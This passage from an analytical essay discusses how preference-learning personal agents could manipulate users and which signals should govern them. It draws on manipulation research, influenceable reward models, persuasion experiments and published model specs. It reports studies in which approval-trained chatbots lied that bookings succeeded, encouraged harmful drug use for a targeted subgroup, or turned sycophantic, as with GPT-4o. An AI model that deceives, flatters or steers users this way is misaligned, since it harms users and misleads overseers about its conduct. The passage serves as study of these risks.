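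Their answers may also be more favorable than those of ordinary users. Compass participants knew the researchers personally or had heard of the study from someone who did, and many would have guessed that it aimed to make scrolling more thoughtful. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, the two feeds appeared in random order, but people who had just answered an interviewer's questions could often tell which feed was based on their answers and might want the effort to have been worthwhile. Both problems affect the count of refinements in the Compass trial less, because people made those changes while using the feed.

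The benefits might also fade. Compass users became less likely to reject its prompts as the sessions went on, but each person used it for at most two and a half hours in total. People may find a prompt interesting in the first week and dismiss it by the tenth. An agent could ask less often when Ruth stops answering, as long as it doesn't treat her silence as approval of what it is doing.

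## How an agent that learns from people can come to manipulate them

The shopping mall gift cards can show how an agent might come to steer people without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent hands out the cards, and its developers score it by how many shoppers accept tracking. Of the shoppers who start with the anonymous $10 card, 47.9% exchange it for the tracked $12 one, while 90.3% of those who start with the tracked card keep it. Both groups have the same two options and, on average, the same tastes, so the agent can nearly double its score by handing over the tracked card first instead of the anonymous one. It would probably learn this after trying each card on only a few dozen shoppers.

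Now suppose the agent also learns what shoppers want from these choices, using the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. If it handed out tracked cards to raise its score, its estimate of the value of anonymity would fall from about $2 to just below zero, because it would be recording a preference that it had produced. It might then stop offering anonymity, and shoppers could no longer make the choices that would correct the estimate.

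The experiment is only an illustration, since no agent took part in it. The card shoppers started with changed what they chose, but there was no sign that it changed what they cared about. An agent that deals with one person for years might change both. If Acquisti and his colleagues are right that people who feel they have little privacy come to value it less, then each time the agent steers someone into giving up some privacy, it could make the next time easier.

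### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation* is influence on choices or preferences that bypasses a person's judgment, or that she would reject if she understood it. Definitions differ, which matters because some laws ban manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines it more narrowly. He says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids this by deceiving them.

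The starting card is not manipulation by Simon's definition, because shoppers could read accurate terms for both cards. It may be manipulation by the broader definition, because shoppers gave no sign of having noticed its effect. Someone would have to explain the effect to them to find out whether they would have rejected it. The agents that recommended more expensive flights to users whose inboxes made them look wealthy come closer to deception, since they usually did not mention cheaper flights that the user had asked for.

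### When an agent's actions can change what a person wants

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the system learns to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly takes an action a in a state s of the world, the state changes, and a reward function R scores the result. They add a second state, θ, for the person. It covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both states at once, with probability

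$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and the score R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) depends on which θ does the scoring.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first and scores it at −100. But the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total is zero after two showings and positive after three. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

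Deciding whose scores should count is difficult. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and an invented two-step example shows how they differ. At each step, Ruth's agent can either send her prompts that make sharing data seem normal or leave her alone. While she is guarded about her data, she scores a step of prompts at −1. While she is relaxed about it, she scores one at +2, because she likes the services on offer. She always scores being left alone at zero. After a step of prompts she is relaxed, and after a step without them she is guarded, whatever her state before.

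| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | If Ruth starts guarded | If Ruth starts relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is at each step | Prompts twice | Prompts twice |
| Final reward | Ruth as she is at the end | Prompts twice | Prompts twice |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she was at the start | Leaves her alone | Prompts twice |
| Myopic reward | Ruth as she is now, ignoring later steps | Leaves her alone | Prompts twice |
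| Natural shifts reward | Ruth as she would have become without the agent | Leaves her alone | Prompts once |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth as she is at each step, but the agent may not alter how she changes | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | Both versions of Ruth, and neither may end up worse off than with no agent | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

Under real-time reward, the agent accepts a loss of 1 to gain 2 later. Final reward is even more permissive, because Ruth ends up relaxed and scores both steps at +2, so her original objection doesn't count. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that plan ahead resemble the real-time version, while the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final or the myopic one.

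Initial and myopic reward protect Ruth if she starts out guarded. But if an earlier app had already made her relaxed, the agent would keep her that way. Initial reward can also push people away from their starting point. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

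The last two notions in the table rule out unwanted influence in this example, but they also stop the agent from sending prompts to a relaxed Ruth who would welcome them. ParetoUD acts only where all versions of a person agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule acts only where all frames agree. It has the same weakness, because when the versions disagree strongly, it may permit the agent only to do nothing. The eighth notion, "privileged reward", uses whichever version of Ruth the designers consider correct, but leaves them to make that difficult choice.

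We can't determine which answer is right from the numbers alone. Suppose Ruth is a reluctant beginner, and the agent, instead of sending prompts, nudges her to go to her running club. She dislikes the first session (−1) and enjoys the second (+2). The model is identical, but now most people would want the agent to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story can make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable.

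Limiting how far ahead an agent plans is only a partial remedy. It removes influence that takes a long time to produce a reward, such as Bob's conversion. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for that reason.

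Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every version of the person and how its actions would change her, but real agents know much less. Carroll and colleagues also define influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and it is unclear what doing nothing means for a personal agent. If Ruth's agent ignores a prompt with a hidden refusal button, it leaves her to the influence of whoever designed the button.

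### Limiting how far an agent may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should limit how they do it. One of their proposed constraints compares the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under some baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

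Here d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, B is the limit on total influence and δ_max is the limit at each step. Another constraint limits how dissatisfied the person can be with what happened when she looks back at the end. Other constraints limit conflict between her short-term wants and long-term values, and forbid the agent from increasing factual errors that affect what she wants.

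The budget and the later verdict partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. A verdict at the end has the same flaw as final reward, because a person the agent has changed may approve of the change, but the budget limits how much the agent could have changed her. The baseline can also be something other than inaction. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the effect on a student with that of a human tutor.

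But the formula adds up the gap at every step, so it counts lasting changes more heavily than brief ones. If an agent helped Ruth become fond of running, that would use some of the budget every week for as long as the fondness lasted. Pushing her into a bad purchase would count only once if the push's effect wore off within days, though a designer would probably want the push to count more heavily than the help.

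Kanwal and Tran do not test the proposal or put numbers on it. They leave open how to represent preferences and measure the distance between them, what the baseline should be, how large the budget and the cap should be, and how to find out whether someone is later dissatisfied. The baseline may be the hardest of these to measure, because nobody can observe what Ruth would have wanted if she had used a different agent. Researchers could randomly give some people the agent and others a plainer version, but this would only estimate average effects across the group.

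### Training on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. These ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the chatbot is meant to help. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what such training does when some users approve of things that harm them.

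The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, training raised the probability of responses the users had liked and lowered that of responses they had disliked. The updated model then held the next round.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

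Ruth's agent is in the same position as the booking assistant whenever it handles her data where she can't see. If she approves of a message saying the agent has shared nothing, training on her approval will favour that message whether or not it is true.

The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users reward harmful answers, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from the users' background information, and behaved badly only with the 2%. Descriptions of users as gullible weren't necessary, because other cues worked too. Treating the groups differently gets the highest score, since treating everyone the same way would lose approval from one group or the other. It also makes the harmful behavior hard to find. The resulting models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency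 to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A personal agent would have more cues than this chatbot did, because it would know far more about its user.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking case, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings and led it to use subtler ways of steering users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

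These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose conditions in which harmful answers won approval. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings was unrealistic because users who followed bad advice went on to have a good experience. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. Larger models from the same period, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

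A milder case affected real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

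Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, and it did well on measures such as ratings and usage. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

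The account supports the theory but is not a controlled test, because the update included several changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. For a personal agent, the failed trial is perhaps more worrying. If training makes an agent better at winning approval, a trial that measures approval will tend to confirm that the agent has improved.

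### How far AI can shift opinions

An agent that learns from what people say could talk them into saying something else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the British public rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

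The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

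This makes Simon's distinction harder to apply. A model that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes is giving reasons, but few people could check them all. In these conversations, whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An agent could mislead someone this way even if its only aim were to be convincing.

People may not complain about being manipulated. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Both versions changed people's beliefs. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to prefer the misleading version.

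People may also resist less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. This would be a serious mistake with a personal agent, which does learn from objections and may treat their absence as agreement.

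Most of these effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An agent that asked Ruth for her settings just after arguing with her could therefore record an opinion she would soon lose and then act on it for years.

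Outside such experiments, people rarely sit through a long argument with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

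The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds strong persuasion in studies but no evidence of it outside them.

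The result is reassuring about hidden political argument, with some reservations. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so some people may have met few of its arguments. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. A personal agent can also get its way without winning arguments. The starting gift card changed choices by 42 points without giving shoppers any reason to prefer either card. That figure measures choices and the others measure opinions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Ruth has more to fear from an agent that controls her defaults than from one that slips arguments into its answers.

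### Safeguards and what has been tested

The simplest safeguard against the gift-card problem is to take away the agent's choice of starting card. If it assigned the cards at random, about 69% of shoppers would accept tracking, and the gap between the two groups would show how much the starting card affected their choices. The mall and cookie-banner experiments support using random assignment to measure influence, but neither included an agent that learned from the results, so they don't show that randomising prevents an agent from steering people over time. Even if the screen were randomised, the agent could still exploit other things, such as by asking Ruth at times when she is tired.

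A stricter version separates the part of the system that learns what Ruth wants from the part that decides how to ask her. In Kanwal and Tran's model, which makes this distinction, the learned policy chooses the agent's actions, while designers and institutions control how the system presents information and options. The learner could then see which default was in force and correct for it, but it couldn't choose the default to get answers that raised its score. No trial has tested this design, and it would fail if the company that chose the screens had as strong an incentive as the agent to increase acceptances.

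Developers could also stop rewarding acceptance, which directly removes the incentive in the gift-card example. But they still have to reward something, and the agent may also be able to influence any substitute that depends on the user's reaction. The evidence for this approach is indirect. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, which doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Williams and colleagues tested filters on approval-based training but did not replace approval with a better measure. Khambatta and colleagues replaced clicks with people's stated ideals, but their experiment was not designed to detect manipulation.

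Checking later for regret would penalise the agent for acceptances that people wish they had refused. Suppose the agent gains one point for each acceptance and loses three for each one that the shopper later regrets. Starting everyone with the tracked card produces about 42 extra acceptances per hundred shoppers, so it lowers the agent's score only if more than 14 of those 42 shoppers regret the choice and say so. People who never noticed the default may not report any regret, so the penalty would have to be large or the check would have to show them what they had given away.

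An agent scored on regret could also learn to prevent people from reporting it. It might reassure Ruth about the sleep tracker, or ask about it only when she was in a good mood. A separate system could instead ask her at random times and show her the same plain list of what she had shared. The small BITE trial asked people to reconsider in a similar way, but no agent was trained on their answers, so it is still unknown whether regret works as a training signal.

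Warnings have better experimental support, at least against open persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when it discloses that it is trying to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation also helps. In both experiments, someone had told the chatbot to persuade, so there was an aim to disclose. An agent that had learned to steer people as an unintended result of training would have no such instruction, and its developers might not know what to warn about.

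Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that correcting its false claims afterwards reversed their effect. These measures would help against an agent that lies, but not in the gift card case, where all the information was accurate.

A last option is for the agent to be absent some of the time. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo used real people's film ratings to simulate viewers who discover their tastes by watching films. Simulated viewers who always followed a recommender watched better films but learned less about what they liked, so they chose worse when it was unavailable. Making the recommender unavailable at random for a small share of the time restored almost all of the lost learning and reduced enjoyment only slightly.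 In Ruth's case, the agent could sometimes pass a prompt to her with no recommendation and no preselected answer. She would get practice at deciding, and the agent would get some choices that its advice had not influenced.

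## Arguments and published rules on which signal should prevail

An agent that never steers its user still has to decide what to do when her instructions, choices and later judgment conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any inference about what a person wants depends on an assumption that did not come from observing her, so more data cannot settle the question. Four such assumptions have serious defenders. They give priority to choices, instructions, reflective endorsement and social norms, respectively.

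The following example separates a person's words, choices and considered judgment. In January, Ruth tells her agent not to share her location with any app. One evening in March, late for dinner, she accepts a taxi app's request for it. The car finds her, and the app keeps recording her location for the next month. In April she finds a map of her movements, including two visits to a clinic, and tells the agent she wishes she had never accepted. In May a different taxi app asks for her location.

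### Choices first

The argument for relying on choices is that people give something up when they make them. Ruth gave up some privacy when she accepted the request, which got her to dinner, but she gave up nothing on the day she gave the January instruction. People's choices can also reflect what they want even when they don't know why they want it. The office workers were wrong to believe that urgency made them want help with emails, but their choices still reflected the effort of replying.

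The main objection is that Ruth did not make the choice alone. The taxi company wrote the prompt, picked the moment and decided how long "Allow" would last, so an agent that defers to her tap also defers to the company. The record can also become more misleading over time. Xu and Li point out that people make less effort to protect information they believe is already available elsewhere, so Ruth may accept more prompts after March only because she thinks it is too late to refuse.

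A defender of relying on choices can reply that the agent should correct for the screen's influence, or count only the choices she would make on any screen, as Bernheim and Rangel proposed. This works well for repeated purchases such as morning coffee, but the agent can learn very little this way from a single hurried tap. Someone also has to decide which choices to discount, and that requires the kind of judgment about her real wishes that taking choices at face value was supposed to avoid.

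### Instructions first

Suppose a woman selling her house tells her estate agent not to reveal the lowest price she would accept. He must keep it secret even if he is sure that revealing it would sell the house faster. He can advise her to change her mind, but he has to follow the instruction unless she does. Because the house is hers, her instruction binds him even if it is poor evidence of what she wants.

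The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a similar account of authority in general, in which a directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than adding one more. The noisy-choice formula instead treats an instruction as a signal with some weight β, which enough taps can outweigh. On Raz's account, no number of taps on other companies' screens adds up to permission. Ruth can also check whether the agent obeyed her instruction, which is much harder when the agent acts on a statistical estimate of her wishes, and she can revoke the instruction at any time.

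However, people give instructions before they know the situations in which those instructions will apply. In January, Ruth may not have been thinking of taxis. She also tapped "Allow" herself in March, and if she can revoke an instruction at any time, perhaps she did so with that tap.

One reply is that she addressed the tap to the taxi company, not her agent, so the agent can treat it as an exception for one ride and leave the rule in place. Whether that is right depends on why she made the rule. If she knows that she accepts anything when she is late, a hurried tap is what she wanted protection from, much as Ulysses told his crew to ignore any orders he gave once he could hear the Sirens. If she forgot about taxis, the tap shows where the rule needs an exception. Her instruction would be worded the same way in both cases, so the agent could ask in January what it should do if she later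 accepts a prompt, though many people would probably have no answer ready.

### Reflective endorsement first

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt based a theory of the person on the distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires, which are about first-order desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he gets something he wants, but against his own will. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on, and an agent that learns only from choices in effect treats its user as one.

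Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. If it gets its authority from a third-order desire, the same question arises again. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively and stop there, just as someone who has checked a sum can stop checking if she has no reason to doubt the result.

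Peter Railton's 1986 version relies on better information. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines an idealised Lonnie who has full knowledge of his body and circumstances and reasons without error. On this account, the good for Lonnie is what his idealised self would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids.

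The adviser considers what to want for the actual person in her actual position. A fully informed Ruth would always know the way home, so she would have no use for a map app, but she could still want the real Ruth, lost in an unfamiliar city, to share her location with one.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that full information leads to a single verdict. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one, and living through one can change how she sees the other. For example, an adviser who had been stalked might find any location sharing unbearable. If a rescue team had once found her on a mountain by her phone signal, she might never switch it off. An adviser with both experiences might judge differently depending on which came first. A smaller version of this problem arose in practice in the trials of reflective feeds, where the interviewer's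 suggestions became part of what people said they wanted. The problem also affects Ruth's verdict in April, which she gave while looking at a map with a clinic on it. She might have been milder if the app had also listed the evenings it got her home.

The other objection is that this position invites paternalism. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they say and coerce them in their own name. An agent would do this in a minor way if it refused to call the taxi because Ruth would have walked had she been better informed.

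Railton's defenders can answer that his theory describes what is good for a person and does not allow others to impose it. An agent can help Ruth reflect and then act on the conclusion she reaches, rather than the one it predicts she would reach. I think this would be a good answer to Berlin if reflection were common, but most of the time Ruth has not reflected on the matter, and then the agent needs some other basis for acting.

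### Social norms first

Contextual integrity starts from the norms of the setting rather than from what Ruth wants. A passenger's position goes to the driver so that he can pick her up, as everyone involved expects. If the company sells the same position to a data broker a month later, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the sale breaks the norm whatever she tapped. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are sound, but critics can challenge a norm by examining how it affects the interests of everyone involved, whether it fits wider ethical and political principles, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting, such as health in medicine.

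An agent can follow norms before it has learned anything about its user. Norms also protect people who never saw the prompt. For example, when Ruth shares her location from a friend's house, she reveals something about the friend. Relying on norms doesn't require Ruth to foresee where her data will end up, which Solove thinks nobody can do.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of AI systems in general, arguing that preferences are the wrong target even for a system that could measure them perfectly. A preference leaves out the values and reasons that produced it, and a person may hold values that she cannot rank on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, just as a good accountant follows professional standards that her client did not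 write. The people the system affects should negotiate the system's standards, they argue.

But norms reflect what most people expect, and Ruth may have good reason to want something else. Many families routinely share their locations, but a woman hiding from a violent relative needs an agent that will refuse to share hers. Companies can also create the expectations that later seem to justify their practices, because people come to expect tracking if every app does it.

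Nissenbaum's theory partly accommodates both points. A person's consent can be one of the terms on which information may flow, and critics can reject a norm that serves only the companies. This suggests that norms should set limits, and people can be stricter about their own data if they like. The agent can't learn from the theory how strict Ruth wants to be, so it still has to consult her words, choices and second thoughts.

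### The four positions applied to Ruth's location

In their simplest forms, the positions give quite different advice.

| Position | March, after the ride | April, after her regret | May, when another taxi app asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices first | Leave the recording on, because she allowed it | Leave it on until she changes the setting | Share |
| Instructions first | Turn it off, because the exception covered one ride | Turn it off, treating her words as a request | Refuse unless she makes an exception |
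| Reflective endorsement first | Tell her that the app is still recording | Turn it off | Ask whether she regretted the ride or only the map |
| Social norms first | Turn it off, because the driver no longer needs it | Turn it off and ask the company to delete the record | Share until the ride ends |

The replies to the objections bring the four positions closer together. An agent that puts choices first but corrects for how the screen presented them would notice that Ruth was choosing a ride and that a month of tracking came with it, so it would have little reason to keep the recording on after April. In their more careful forms, none of the four implies that one tap cancels the January rule for every app.

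They still disagree about May, when the instruction forbids a flow that the norms of taxi travel allow. Sometimes the agent can avoid the conflict. It could offer to give the driver a street corner as the pickup point, which reveals much less than live tracking, although a strict reading of "location" would rule that out too.

### How reversibility, stakes and the cost of asking change the answer

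Often the agent can simply ask. Let p be the probability that Ruth would want to share, B the benefit to her if she would, L the harm if she would not, and k the cost of interrupting her. If withholding is worth zero, and if she answers correctly when asked, the other two options are worth

$$\text{share: } pB - (1-p)L, \qquad \text{ask: } pB - k.$$

Asking is best when k is smaller than both pB and (1 − p)L. The table uses invented figures, with B set at 2. A harm of 1 stands for a disclosure Ruth can mostly undo, and a harm of 10 for one she can't.

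| Harm (L) | Cost of asking (k) | Withhold if p is | Ask if p is | Share if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | below 25% | 25% to 50% | above 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | below 25% | 25% to 95% | above 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | below 33% | never | above 33% |
| 10 | 1.5 | below 75% | 75% to 85% | above 85% |

Suppose that an agent that gives more weight to Ruth's tap puts p at 80%, while one that gives more weight to her instruction puts it at 30%. When the harm is permanent and asking is easy, both agents ask, so their disagreement has no practical effect. When the harm is slight and asking is difficult, the first agent shares and the second withholds, but a mistake matters less. The hard case is the last row, where asking is difficult, perhaps because Ruth is driving. There the first agent interrupts her and the second keeps quiet.

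Someone who puts instructions first would object to turning Ruth's rule into a probability, because breaking it wrongs her even if she turns out not to mind. The calculation also assumes that her answer is reliable, but people in the message-writing experiments approved drafts without noticing the private details in them. A specific question such as "Share your location with this driver until 8.15?" is therefore likely to work better than a general request for approval.

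Reversibility also depends on which action the agent is considering. Stopping the taxi app's recording is easy to undo, so the agent can do it on weak evidence. Deleting the existing record is hard to undo, and Ruth may one day need it to show where she was. An agent that offers to clean up after sharing, as the people Xu and Li surveyed wanted, should therefore treat stopping and deleting as separate decisions.

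### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. In the January 2026 text, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills.

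They apply a similar test to engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. They also ask Claude to give weight to both a user's immediate interests and her long-term flourishing.

Other passages limit how far Claude should take this. Users have a right to make decisions about their own lives, so Claude can voice concern about a request but should then respect their wishes. It should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on widely shared views, such as that flattery and manipulation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. The guidance combines parts of every position except choices first, and mostly leaves the balance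 between them to Claude's judgment.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and other material it receives as information, not as commands. If the taxi app's request reached a Claude-based agent in such material, the agent would have to base its decision on Ruth's instructions, however firmly the company worded the request.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. The new text covers memory and inferred preferences in some detail, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes:

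- A preference that the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
- The model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user tells it to.
- It should keep what the user said apart from what it concluded, and must not claim to have deleted something when it does not know.
- If a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details change.
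- It should respect contextual integrity. If a user once mentioned that she was pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it.

Under these rules, Ruth's tap in March would count as an exception to her January instruction, which would stay in force. The agent also could not assure her in April that the taxi company had erased its record of her movements.

OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about relying on what users would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can point out, for instance, that she may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.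 This rule follows the same reasoning as the reply to Berlin. In the same passage, OpenAI criticises models that optimise for immediate approval, which was the problem with GPT-4o in 2025.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In September 2025 it had told agents to stay within an agreed scope, prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. The October 2026 rewrite lowered the principle on side effects to the level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

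Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The bill payment is a fair example, since almost nobody would want an agent to pay a stranger's account without checking. Ruth's request in May is harder, because her instruction is old, her exception went badly and she may still want a taxi.

Both companies also rank the developer of an application above its user in most matters, although Anthropic reserves some protections that developers cannot remove. The argument from authority supports Ruth's control over her own agent, but not the control of a taxi company that builds an assistant and writes instructions that outrank hers. Both companies also admit that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. The difference can be large, as with the agents that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy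 users who had asked for the cheapest.

### Opt-out signals in browsers

Some laws give a standing instruction priority over later choices. Global Privacy Control is a setting in a browser or extension that sends every website the user visits a request not to sell her data or share it for targeted advertising. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer it. Businesses covered by California's privacy law have to honour it, and about a dozen US states have similar requirements. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle accusations by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored such signals.

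California's regulations cover conflicts like Ruth's. If the signal contradicts a setting in which she allowed one business to sell her data, the business has to obey the signal, but may tell her about the conflict and ask for her consent. For a loyalty scheme, the business can ask her to confirm that she wants to leave, and can ignore the signal for that scheme if she does not confirm. So if Ruth doesn't answer, the signal still applies in most cases, but the pharmacy can ignore it for its scheme, even though the pharmacy wants her data and writes the question itself.

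The California Opt Me Out Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies that make browsers to include an easy-to-find setting for sending an opt-out signal. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers only browsers, and a signal from Ruth's browser would not have affected the taxi app on her phone. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have applied to mobile operating systems.

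The signal is also crude. It is a single refusal, so she cannot use it to treat her running club and her pharmacy differently. It restricts the sale and sharing of data but not its collection.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would require websites to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent, and would require the makers of the larger browsers to provide a way to send them. After a refusal, a website would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. News publishers and other media services would not have to follow the signals. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend or reject the proposal. The browser requirement would begin only four years after the law came into force.

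Such a setting could deliver much of the time saving that Farronato and colleagues estimated for a single browser-level choice. Its effect on privacy would depend heavily on the default. In the EU, websites generally need consent before they place advertising cookies, and a user who never opens the setting has not consented. In California, businesses can generally sell an adult's data until she objects.

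### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

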